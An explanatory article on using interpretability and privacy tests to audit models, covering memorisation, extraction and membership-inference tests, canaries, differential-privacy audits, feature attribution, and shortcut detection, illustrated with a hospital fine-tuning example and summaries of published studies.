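# Using interpretability methods for model auditing and privacy review

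## What are overfitting, noise-fitting, memorisation and leakage, and how are they measured from outside a model?

Interpretability research studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Its methods examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the values the model computes while processing an input, and records of its training. A model audit is an inspection to decide whether a model is fit for use. A privacy review is a narrower audit of what the model reveals about the people in its training data. The standard privacy tests work from outside the model, using only its inputs and outputs. How much an auditor gains by looking inside depends on what those tests can already detect and what they miss.

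One example can illustrate all four faults. Suppose a hospital takes a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on 50,000 notes about its own patients. The finished model drafts discharge summaries and proposes a diagnosis code for each patient.

The model overfits if it learns details of those 50,000 notes that don't reflect the underlying medicine and does worse on new patients as a result. The usual sign is that it gets more codes right on the training notes than on new ones, such as 98% on the training notes and 80% on next month's. Noise-fitting is the narrower problem of learning errors in the notes, such as mistyped codes, as if they were medicine. Memorisation means that the model retains something about one patient's note that it would lack if the hospital had left that note out. Leakage is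 any way a person with access to the model can learn about someone in the training data. For example, the model might finish a sentence from a real note. It might reveal only that a certain patient's note was in the set, but even that is harmful if the set came from an HIV clinic.

A model can memorise records without a measurable gap between its training and test accuracy. Suppose the hospital's model stores the codes of 200 patients outright and predicts everything else from general patterns. Those patients make up 0.4% of the training set, so they can raise training accuracy above accuracy on new notes by at most 0.4 percentage points. If the auditor tests the model on 2,000 new notes and it is right on about 90% of them, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by 0.7 points either way, which is enough to hide the gap. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that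 label memorisation, averaged over the training records, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A large gap therefore means that the model memorised many labels, but a small gap does not rule out a few hundred.

### Random labels and rare patients

A neural network flexible enough to fit noise can still do well on new data, contrary to what classical theory led people to expect. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, every label was replaced with a random one unrelated to the picture, so a network could get the labels right only by storing them. An image network with about 1.65 million weights got 100% of the random training labels right, but only 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes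 would yield. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again scored 100% on the training images, and 85.75% on test images.

The team then corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily with the share of noise, so a single network was learning both the real pattern and the false labels. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights meant to discourage this, did not stop the same network from fitting random labels, though a different network, AlexNet, failed to converge with the penalty on. A perfect score on the hospital's training notes is therefore no evidence about what the model learned. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the still-open theoretical question of why the learning algorithm generalises well when it has no simple class of models to choose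 from.

Feldman explains memorisation by the fact that real data contain a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. A hospital might have thousands of notes on pneumonia but only one on some metabolic disorder. Remembering that note's diagnosis code will help if similar patients turn up later, but not if the note is an anomaly or contains a typing error. No algorithm can tell which from a single example, so one that aims for the lowest error on new patients must memorise both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones.

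He quantified this with a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. Each example that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error, where n is the number of samples. In a setting with ten classes where the best possible error is about 15%, a learner that does not fit the lone examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

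The theorem applies only when the recorded label is the one most likely to be correct. A model need not memorise a mislabelled note that has plenty of correctly labelled neighbours, and doing so can hurt its performance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, finds it unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model with new combinations of rare features. More importantly for privacy, Feldman's argument covers the label of a rare case, here the diagnosis code, and gives no reason why a model should need the patient's name or telephone number.

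*SoK* (2023), a review of the memorisation literature, points out that mislabelled records and valuable rare ones look statistically the same during training. Finding memorisation therefore does not establish that a model has fitted noise. The privacy risk falls on unusual patients, who are also the easiest to recognise. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that clinical models memorise rare patient profiles even after the data holder has removed identifying details.

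### Measuring memorisation of one record

The definition of memorisation contains a "would have", and the cleanest measure takes it literally: train with the record, train without it, and compare. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's label measure to text this way. For a record x,

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S].

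Here S is a random subset of the data, A(S) is the model that training on S produces, and M is a score for how well that model does on x. In this case the score is per-token accuracy, the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly from the true text before them. E is the average over random subsets and the randomness of training.

Suppose the hospital trains eight models on random halves of its notes, and the note on the metabolic disorder is in the training data of four of them. Those four predict 90, 86, 88 and 84% of its tokens, an average of 87%. The other four predict 41, 44, 39 and 44%, an average of 42%. The note's score is 0.87 − 0.42 = 0.45, so nearly half its text is predictable only to models that have seen it. For a note consisting of standard discharge advice, the models trained on it average 97% and the others 95%, so the score is 0.02. This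 low score means that the models memorised very little from the second note, even though they can recite it almost word for word.

Zhang and colleagues did the same at scale, training 400 models for each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million weights and trained on a random quarter of some two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. In a collection of news pages, an old press report typed in capitals scored 0.65, a story about a suspended schoolboy 0.28, and a form-letter item about stock options 0.04. The models made 60 passes through their data, though their accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. Current models usually make far fewer passes, so the ranking of documents is more informative about them than the size of the scores.

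The measure underestimates memorisation in two cases that a hospital would encounter. Some records are so garbled that even models trained on them predict them badly, and these score low whatever the weights retain. Duplicated text is a worse problem. If a doctor pastes the same history into ten successive notes, leaving out one note changes almost nothing, so each scores near zero even though the model has memorised the history. Leaving out all of a patient's notes together fixes this. The measure also requires hundreds of training runs, which is more than most auditors can manage. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition unchanged, then looks for an alternative that needs less computation.

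### Extraction and membership inference

An extraction test tries to get a training record out of the model without any retraining. The auditor splits a training note into a prefix and a continuation, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it produces the continuation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), lists the variants in use. A continuation is discoverable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the true prefix, and k-extractable if a prefix of k tokens is enough. It is extractable, a more demanding standard, if someone without the training data could construct a prompt that produces it. Looser versions accept near copies, up to some number of edits.

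The result of a memorisation test can depend on how the auditor samples from the model. Under greedy decoding, the model always emits the most likely next token, so the test has only one chance to produce the full continuation. Suppose the auditor instead samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the full continuation has a 1% chance of appearing in any one attempt. Over 100 attempts, it appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Greedy decoding may well miss it. Xiong and colleagues cite work in which random sampling nearly doubled the measured risk.

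A successful completion can also mislead, since any competent model will finish "take with food and plenty of" without having seen the patient's file. To correct for this, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, give the model 50 tokens of a record, ask for the next 10, and count the near matches. They then subtract the number it gets on similar records it never trained on.

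Membership inference is an easier task for the attacker, who already has a record, perhaps a note obtained from an insurer, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The simplest method computes the model's loss on each note, which is low when the model predicts the text well, and flags every note whose loss is below some threshold. Bland notes have a low loss in any model, so stronger methods compare the loss with that of reference models. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference to succeed, which is consistent with the calculation for the 200 patients.

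Researchers usually report two figures for a membership test. The first is AUC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms. It is the chance that a random member of the training set gets a higher membership score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second is the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of members the test catches when its threshold lets it wrongly flag 1% of non-members. The second figure is more useful for privacy because AUC can be close to 0.5 even when an attacker can identify some members with certainty. For example, if a test identifies 5% of the patients in a training set with certainty and does no better than guessing on the rest, its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, but its true-positive rate at 1% false positives is about 6%, six times what guessing would give.

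The success of a membership inference attack depends on how the model was trained. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks on models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, trained from scratch on web text. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Attacks can be much more accurate when a model is fine-tuned on a small private collection, as the hospital's is. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion weights, on several text collections without privacy protection, and their best attack averaged an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00.

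Many earlier successes against large models were spurious. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks had mostly detected differences between the two groups of text, typically because researchers took members from before a cut-off date and non-members from after it. If the hospital compares notes from 2023 with notes from 2026, new drug names alone will separate them. Cebere and colleagues give the extreme example of a "model" that ignores its data altogether. A careless audit that compares books from before 2020 with books from after 2023 would still find leakage in this model.

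### Canaries and differential privacy

Auditors can remove this problem by using canaries, which are artificial records such as an invented patient with a random reference number. The auditor writes 1,000 canaries, inserts a random half into the training data, and then uses the model's behaviour to try to tell the two halves apart. Because the selection is random, any difference in the model's behaviour between the two halves comes from training. Cebere and colleagues compare this to a randomised controlled trial, and tests on existing records to an observational study.

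Besides the membership figures, canary audits often report exposure. The auditor lists every possible value of the secret and ranks these candidates by the probability the model gives each. Exposure is log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one). A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. If the true code ranks tenth, exposure is log₂(10,000/10), or about 10, and if it ranks first, exposure reaches its maximum of 13.3. Exposure rises above its baseline well before the model will output the code.

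Differential privacy turns the same with-and-without comparison into a guarantee. A training procedure M, with its built-in randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In differential privacy, ε limits how much one record can change the odds of any training outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure". The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a version of ordinary training that caps each record's influence on each weight update and then adds random noise.

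The definition bears directly on membership tests. Let D contain a given patient's note and D′ lack it, and let S be all the trained models on which the attacker's test raises its flag. Then the left side is the true-positive rate and the right side is e^ε times the false-positive rate. Under pure differential privacy it follows that

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

A test with a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1% therefore implies an epsilon of at least ln 30, about 3.4. Applying the definition to the opposite event, where the test raises no flag, gives a second bound of ln(0.99/0.70), about 0.35. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses the larger of the two, as is standard.

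The formula can also be used to convert a promised epsilon into an upper limit on an attack's true-positive rate. At 1% false positives, the limit is 2.7% for an epsilon of 1 and 55% for an epsilon of 4. An epsilon of 8 allows almost any true-positive rate, although actual attacks may do much worse than the limit.

The figure of 3.4 assumes that the auditor knows both rates exactly. If the rates are estimated from 1,000 independent trials with the record and 1,000 without, the 95% intervals extend down to 27% for true positives and up to 1.8% for false positives, and the auditor can defend an epsilon of only about 2.7. With 100 trials of each, it falls to about 1.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positives, because one or two chance alarms change the ratio so much. Strictly, each trial should also be a separate training run. Audits that plant many canaries in a single run need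 their own statistical analysis, which researchers have since developed.

The proof behind DP-SGD gives an upper bound on epsilon, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, there is a mistake in the code or the mathematics. If it is far below, either the model leaks less than the proof allows or the attack was weak. Marek and colleagues show how hard it is to tell which. When the fine-tuning data resembled the original training data, their best attack reached an average AUC of 0.78 at an epsilon of 8 and 0.64 at 0.1. A simpler attack on the same models scored 0.55 and 0.51 respectively, so an auditor who used only that attack would have declared them safe.

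Protecting privacy during training lowers accuracy. On images of house numbers, Feldman cites 82.7% accuracy with privacy protection and 92.8% without it, and his theory predicts that rare groups lose the most accuracy. For the hospital, these are the patients with the unusual disease, who are also most at risk without the protection.

### What canary audits now achieve

For years developers planted random strings, called canaries, in training data and reported low memorisation because their models hardly remembered them, while other researchers extracted real text from similar models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced the conflict to the canaries, which were hard to remember. The paper's best canary design ends in a token that occurs nowhere else in the data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, this design raised the true-positive rate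 at 1% false positives from 4.2% to 49.6%. Real patient notes don't contain such an invented token, so the result describes a worst case, which is what the privacy guarantee is about.

They also audited models fine-tuned with a proven epsilon of 4, using only the finished models' token probabilities. The audit gave a lower bound on epsilon of about 1, whereas random canaries had given zero or close to it. This took roughly a hundred exposures to each canary, and the audit found nothing after a single pass. With 100 guesses, all correct, the method could certify an epsilon of at most 2.99 at 99% confidence.

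Work on image models shows the same pattern. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes the most revealing canaries instead of guessing them and obtains floors several times higher than before, though the advantage becomes unreliable at an epsilon of 1, where the added noise hides the signal. *UniAud* (2025) reports that the best earlier floor from outputs alone was about 1.3 for a true ceiling of 4. It improves on that floor and comes near the roughly 2.2 that auditors get with much deeper access and a thousand times as many training runs. Even good audits therefore reach a floor of perhaps half the proven ceiling.

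The newest canaries are designed to be realistic. Mitchell and colleagues, at Google, had a language model write them at a high "temperature", which makes its choices more random, so that they read like odd but possible emails. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, on the Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries included in the training data and 3,000 left out. These canaries gave stronger membership signals than any rival type. The team also had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 artificial emails and trained a second model on them. They could still detect and partly reconstruct canaries through the second model, though the signal was considerably weaker than with direct access to the first. A hospital that plans to release artificial notes in place of its model would therefore still have to test them. The team calls a low reading "a necessary but often insufficient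 condition" for privacy.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives the best reason for that caution. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to sort bank customers' queries, with a secret four-digit code in each canary's expected answer. When the training query also contained the code, the model learned to copy it, and median exposure measured with the code hidden was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. When the code was blacked out in the training query, exposure reached its ceiling of 13.3 by 16 repetitions. Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared. At a constant learning rate, eight appearances early in training gave an exposure of 3.7, while eight late ones gave the maximum. For canaries that appeared four times, exposure rose from 3.4 to the ceiling when the researchers added others that appeared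 more often.

A hospital could get almost any result from such a test through its choice of canaries. If its canaries carry the patient's number in both the note and the summary, the model will look safe, but this will be weak evidence that a diagnosis appearing only in the summary is safe too. Canaries have to resemble the records at risk in where the sensitive information appears, as well as in style.

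These methods require the auditor to intervene before training, which outsiders can seldom do. Rossi and colleagues instead use strings that are already random, such as the cryptographic hashes in program code. An auditor can generate any number of new hashes of the same type and check whether the model ranks the real one above them. This requires no retraining, and the real and generated hashes come from the same distribution. The method would work on clinical notes only if they contain identifiers generated by a known random process. Cebere and colleagues use ordinary members and non-members of the training set, estimate how well the two groups could be told apart without the model, and correct for that. The correction works only to the extent that the groups overlap.

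### What there is to look at inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For example, a head might copy the drug name from the first line of a note to the place where the dose belongs. A second block in the layer then processes each position separately, using many small units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

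The weights determine what every head and neuron does, and they stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers that the layers, heads and neurons produce for a particular input, so they change with each input. Nemecek and colleagues built a very small transformer for DNA sequences, with four layers, eight attention heads per layer, 512 numbers per position and about 12.9 million weights in total. The Gemma model in the Google audit has roughly a thousand times as many weights.

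An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs. Some services return only text, while others also return token probabilities, which most of the tests above need. White-box access adds the weights and activations. (In the literature on differential privacy, "white-box" often means that the auditor also saw every intermediate step of training.) Access to the training data is a separate matter. Marek and colleagues could not run their benchmark on GPT-4 or Gemini, which lack detailed probabilities and have undisclosed training sets, or on Llama, which has public weights but undisclosed training data.

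The hospital has the weights, notes and training code, but outside tests cover only what somebody thought to test. If a thousand prompts fail to extract a patient's note, the model may not have stored it, or another prompt may work. Canaries show only whether the model memorised the canaries themselves. The counterfactual score does measure memorisation of individual real notes, but it requires training the model many times. Someone who can read the weights and activations might hope to find stored text without guessing the prompt for it, recognise a training note by the activations it produces, or see that the model's diagnosis code depends on a clerk's typing habit. If the methods work, the auditor could also locate the fault in the model, which would give an engineer something to repair.

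## Can explanations of predictions show that a model relies on noise or on quirks of its dataset?

Suppose a clerk on the hospital's respiratory ward types "resp r/v" at the top of every note, and most patients on that ward have pneumonia. A model can score well by assigning the pneumonia code whenever the phrase appears. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. It predicts the right answer in one dataset for reasons unconnected with the disease, and it stops working when the clerk leaves. Unlike a mistyped code, the phrase also predicts pneumonia in the hospital's held-out notes, so comparing training and test accuracy won't reveal the model's reliance on it.

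An auditor who could see which words led the model to each code might catch the problem quickly. Feature attribution is meant to show this by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to one output. Each word in a note gets a score, while the scores for an image form a heatmap over its pixels, also called a saliency map.

### Attribution on a model with two inputs

Take a model small enough to check by hand. It computes a pneumonia score from x₁, a blood marker of inflammation scaled to run from 0 to 1, and x₂, which is 1 if the clerk's phrase appears and 0 if it does not:

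f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂.

A patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 gets a score of 6, and the auditor wants to know how much of it comes from the phrase.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. It is 2 + 3x₂ for the marker and 1 + 3x₁ for the phrase, so this patient's scores are 5 and 4. These scores describe the effect of small changes to this patient's inputs, and they need not add up to the output. They also mislead where the output has levelled off. If risk rises with a marker only until the marker reaches a certain level, the marker's gradient above that level is zero, even for a patient whose high risk comes entirely from the marker.

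Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging each feature's gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the patient's input, then multiplying by the feature's change from the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the marker's gradient rises evenly from 2 to 5 along the path, so its score is 3.5. The phrase's score is 2.5, and the two scores add up to 6, the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's.

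A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average amount an input adds when the inputs are switched from baseline to actual values one at a time, taken over every possible order. If the marker is switched first, it adds f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 2. If it is switched second, it adds f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 5. Its Shapley value is the average, 3.5, and the phrase's is the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5. The two methods agree here because the model is simple, but they generally differ. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations to evaluate, so SHAP, the most common method of this kind, usually estimates the values.

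The answer depends on the baseline. If the auditor compares the same patient with a more typical one, who has a marker of 0.5 and no phrase, the Shapley values become 1.75 for the marker and 3.25 for the phrase. The phrase is now the more important input, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

### Additive models and jagged curves

Some models need no attribution method because their structure is simple enough to plot. An additive model has the form

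f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

with a constant b and one curve per input. The hospital might use one to predict a complication from age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values. The auditor can plot every curve, and together the plots are the whole model. This isn't possible for the hospital's language model, in which the effect of each word depends on the others.

If a model has fit noise, its curve in such a plot will be jagged where there are few patients. Suppose 10% of patients of any age have the complication. At age 60 the hospital has 1,200 patients, and chance moves the observed rate by about 0.9 percentage points either way. At age 97 it has 12 patients, and chance moves the rate by about 9 points. There is about an 11% chance that three or more of those 12 will have the complication, which would put the observed rate at 25% or higher. If ten ages have only 12 patients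 each, the chance of at least one spike of this size is about 69%. A flexible curve will follow a spike at age 97, and the model will then predict a high risk for the next 97-year-old.

To check a suspicious spike, the auditor refits the model on resampled data. The auditor draws 50,000 records at random from the original 50,000, returning each one after drawing it, fits the model again, and repeats this perhaps 200 times. Around age 60 the 200 curves will nearly coincide. At 97 they will fan out, because each resample contains a different number of copies of the three patients behind the spike. About a fifth of the resamples will contain one copy or none, and there the spike will mostly vanish. If a patient has several records, the auditor should resample whole patients, since otherwise repeated records make the curve look more stable than it is. (A spike that rests on three patients also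 gives away something about them to anyone who sees the plot.)

Refitting detects only noise that varies from sample to sample. If a laboratory enters 0 whenever a test is missing, the curve will have a kink at zero in every resample. Some stable jumps reflect real effects, such as a change in treatment at a fixed age limit. To tell real effects from quirks of the data, the auditor needs someone who knows the hospital, and preferably data from another year.

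Correlated inputs can also make explanations change from one refit to the next. If two laboratory values rise and fall together, one refit may give most of the weight to the first and the next refit to the second, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. An auditor who sees two correlated features swap ranks between refits should report them as a pair.

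Additive models also make it easy to see a weakness of attribution. When the prediction is a sum of curves, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give an input the score fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. This score measures the curve's height at the patient's value, not its slope. If the patient's value falls on the steepest part of a jagged curve, where the curve crosses its average, the score is zero. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result for methods whose scores add up in this way. For models as flexible as neural networks, and without further assumptions, a user of such scores can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether the output is sensitive to a given input. This is a worst case over all possible models, so it doesn't mean the scores are always useless. Bilodeau and colleagues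 recommend changing the input many times and recording what the model does.

### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

The best-known success comes from the early pandemic, when many groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt and audited such models. As was usual at the time, the training data combined 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 positive ones that volunteers had collected from journal figures and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

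The team then computed heatmaps with a variant of Integrated Gradients. Some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the corners of the image, arrows, or the letters that radiographers add to mark left and right, which differed in style between the sources. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much.

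DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish data, so a model could rely on that shortcut in both datasets and keep some of its accuracy.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the same fault one step earlier, in models that learn general-purpose representations without labels for any particular task. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Researchers already called models that are right for the wrong reasons "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Such faults matter to the hospital because it also builds on a model that someone else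 trained.

They trained a COVID-19 classifier on the representations of PubMedCLIP, a medical image model, using 2,597 X-rays from the American source and 535 from the internet collection. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the internet images, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the negatives. The explanation method splits the similarity between two images into contributions from pairs of regions, one in each image. It showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-positive X-rays as similar partly because both images had text written on them, which the auditor could see without a record of where each image came from.

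The team found related faults in general image models. CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the photograph. When the researchers put the logo on every image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models used the truck itself, which suggests that the training method matters as well as the data. In a factory inspection task, the explanations showed that a simple defect detector relied partly on fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better image-resizing method, which smooths out that detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

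In both studies, the researchers used heatmaps to choose which cue to alter. The convincing evidence was the change in the model's behaviour when they altered it. Both teams also had good reason to suspect their X-ray data from the start, and the letters and logos were easy to see.

### Do the heatmaps depend on what the model learned?

A heatmap can look sensible without containing any information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains one network on true labels and another on shuffled labels, then compares their maps for the same test images. The shuffled-label network is trained until it gets more than 95% of its labels right, as in the random-label experiment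 of Zhang and colleagues, so it has fitted only noise. If a method produces the same map for both networks, it cannot help an auditor find noise-fitting.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map when the weights were random. With Integrated Gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the prediction, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such a map from the network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

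Later work has described limits of the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the random-weights test gives different results on different tasks, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. New methods can still fail them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from one new method, SplitLRP, had a similarity of about 0.99 or more to the originals after the researchers randomised the model's last three layers.

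The most damaging recent evidence comes from Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), who tested in *Feature salience* whether heatmaps can distinguish a cue that a model uses from one that it doesn't. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. The first network relied on the watermark, as its AUC fell from 0.92 on test images like its training images to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

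All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever network they explained. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or useless during training explained 2% or 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a model, gave similar pictures. When the researchers recoded the images so that dark pixels had high values, two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark.

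The study used one standard type of image network and each method's default settings, so other combinations may do better. Its results still change how one should read the COVID-19 heatmaps, because these might have highlighted bright letters on a dark X-ray for any model, including one that ignored the letters. This objection does not apply to the swap experiment.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

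An auditor usually doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as spurious if adding a cue changed its answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

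They then measured how closely the heatmaps matched the location of the tag, on a scale where 1 is identical and unrelated images score near 0. On hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods for spurious models, and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal models shown the same tag. On dog photographs, the ranges nearly coincided, at 0.71 to 0.88 for spurious models and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. No method reliably indicated that the model depended on the blur.

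The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who hadn't been warned about possible spurious cues, the median rating of a model that relied on such a cue was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. So the explanations made people a little warier, but not enough to reject the model. Even among those who had been warned, the median was 2 only in the group that used TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept for which the user supplies examples. TCAV works only if the user has already thought of the cue.

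Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple images of shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of model had produced it. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, against 50% for guessing. The heatmaps therefore differ, but the classifier learned to tell them apart from labelled examples of each cue, which an auditor facing an unknown cue does not have.

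More recent user studies measure a different skill, whether people can predict a model's answers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies the heatmap's overlap with the region that determines the answer, from 100% down to 55%. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), some participants trained with an uninformative map that marked whatever was visually conspicuous, and they predicted the model's answers worse than people who saw no map. This is worrying given Clark and colleagues' finding, because an attribution map dominated by conspicuous features resembles the map that made people's predictions worse.

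Searching many explanations by computer looks more promising than showing them to people one at a time. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for recurring sounds in the parts of recordings that explanations mark as important. The researchers planted five spurious cues, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The system clearly identified three and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without shortcuts. This is the best result here on cues nobody specified in advance, though four shortcuts are too few to establish a detection rate.

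Auditors can also look for shortcuts without heatmaps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that respond to only one property of an image, such as sharpness. If one of them can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset, a model trained on that dataset could learn the same shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It can find cues like the blur, which heatmaps missed, but it doesn't show whether a particular model uses them.

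For text, *UNMASK* (2026) screens a classifier by examining cases where a cue points to the wrong answer. Suppose 400 of the hospital's notes contain "resp r/v" but have a correct code other than pneumonia, and the model assigns pneumonia to 48 of them, or 12%. Among 4,000 other non-pneumonia notes without the phrase, it assigns pneumonia to 160, or 4%. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance. The model might still be responding to something that accompanies the phrase, such as signs that the patient is older, so the method then edits the text and checks whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* runs the screen on training data. A model that has memorised its training labels will get many of those 400 notes right despite the phrase, so the hospital should run the screen on new notes as well. An auditor can automate the screen for thousands of phrases, provided they allow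 for the number of tests.

### What a map allows an auditor to say

If the map looks wrong, for example because it highlights the clerk's phrase, the auditor has a hypothesis to test. Suppose one model in five relies on such a phrase, and the map highlights it in 90% of those models and in 80% of the rest. The highlight then raises the probability of reliance only from 20% to 22%. Editing the notes gives much stronger evidence. If deleting the phrase from 500 notes changes 140 codes, and deleting a neutral phrase of the same length changes 10, the auditor can report that the model relies on the phrase, and roughly how often.

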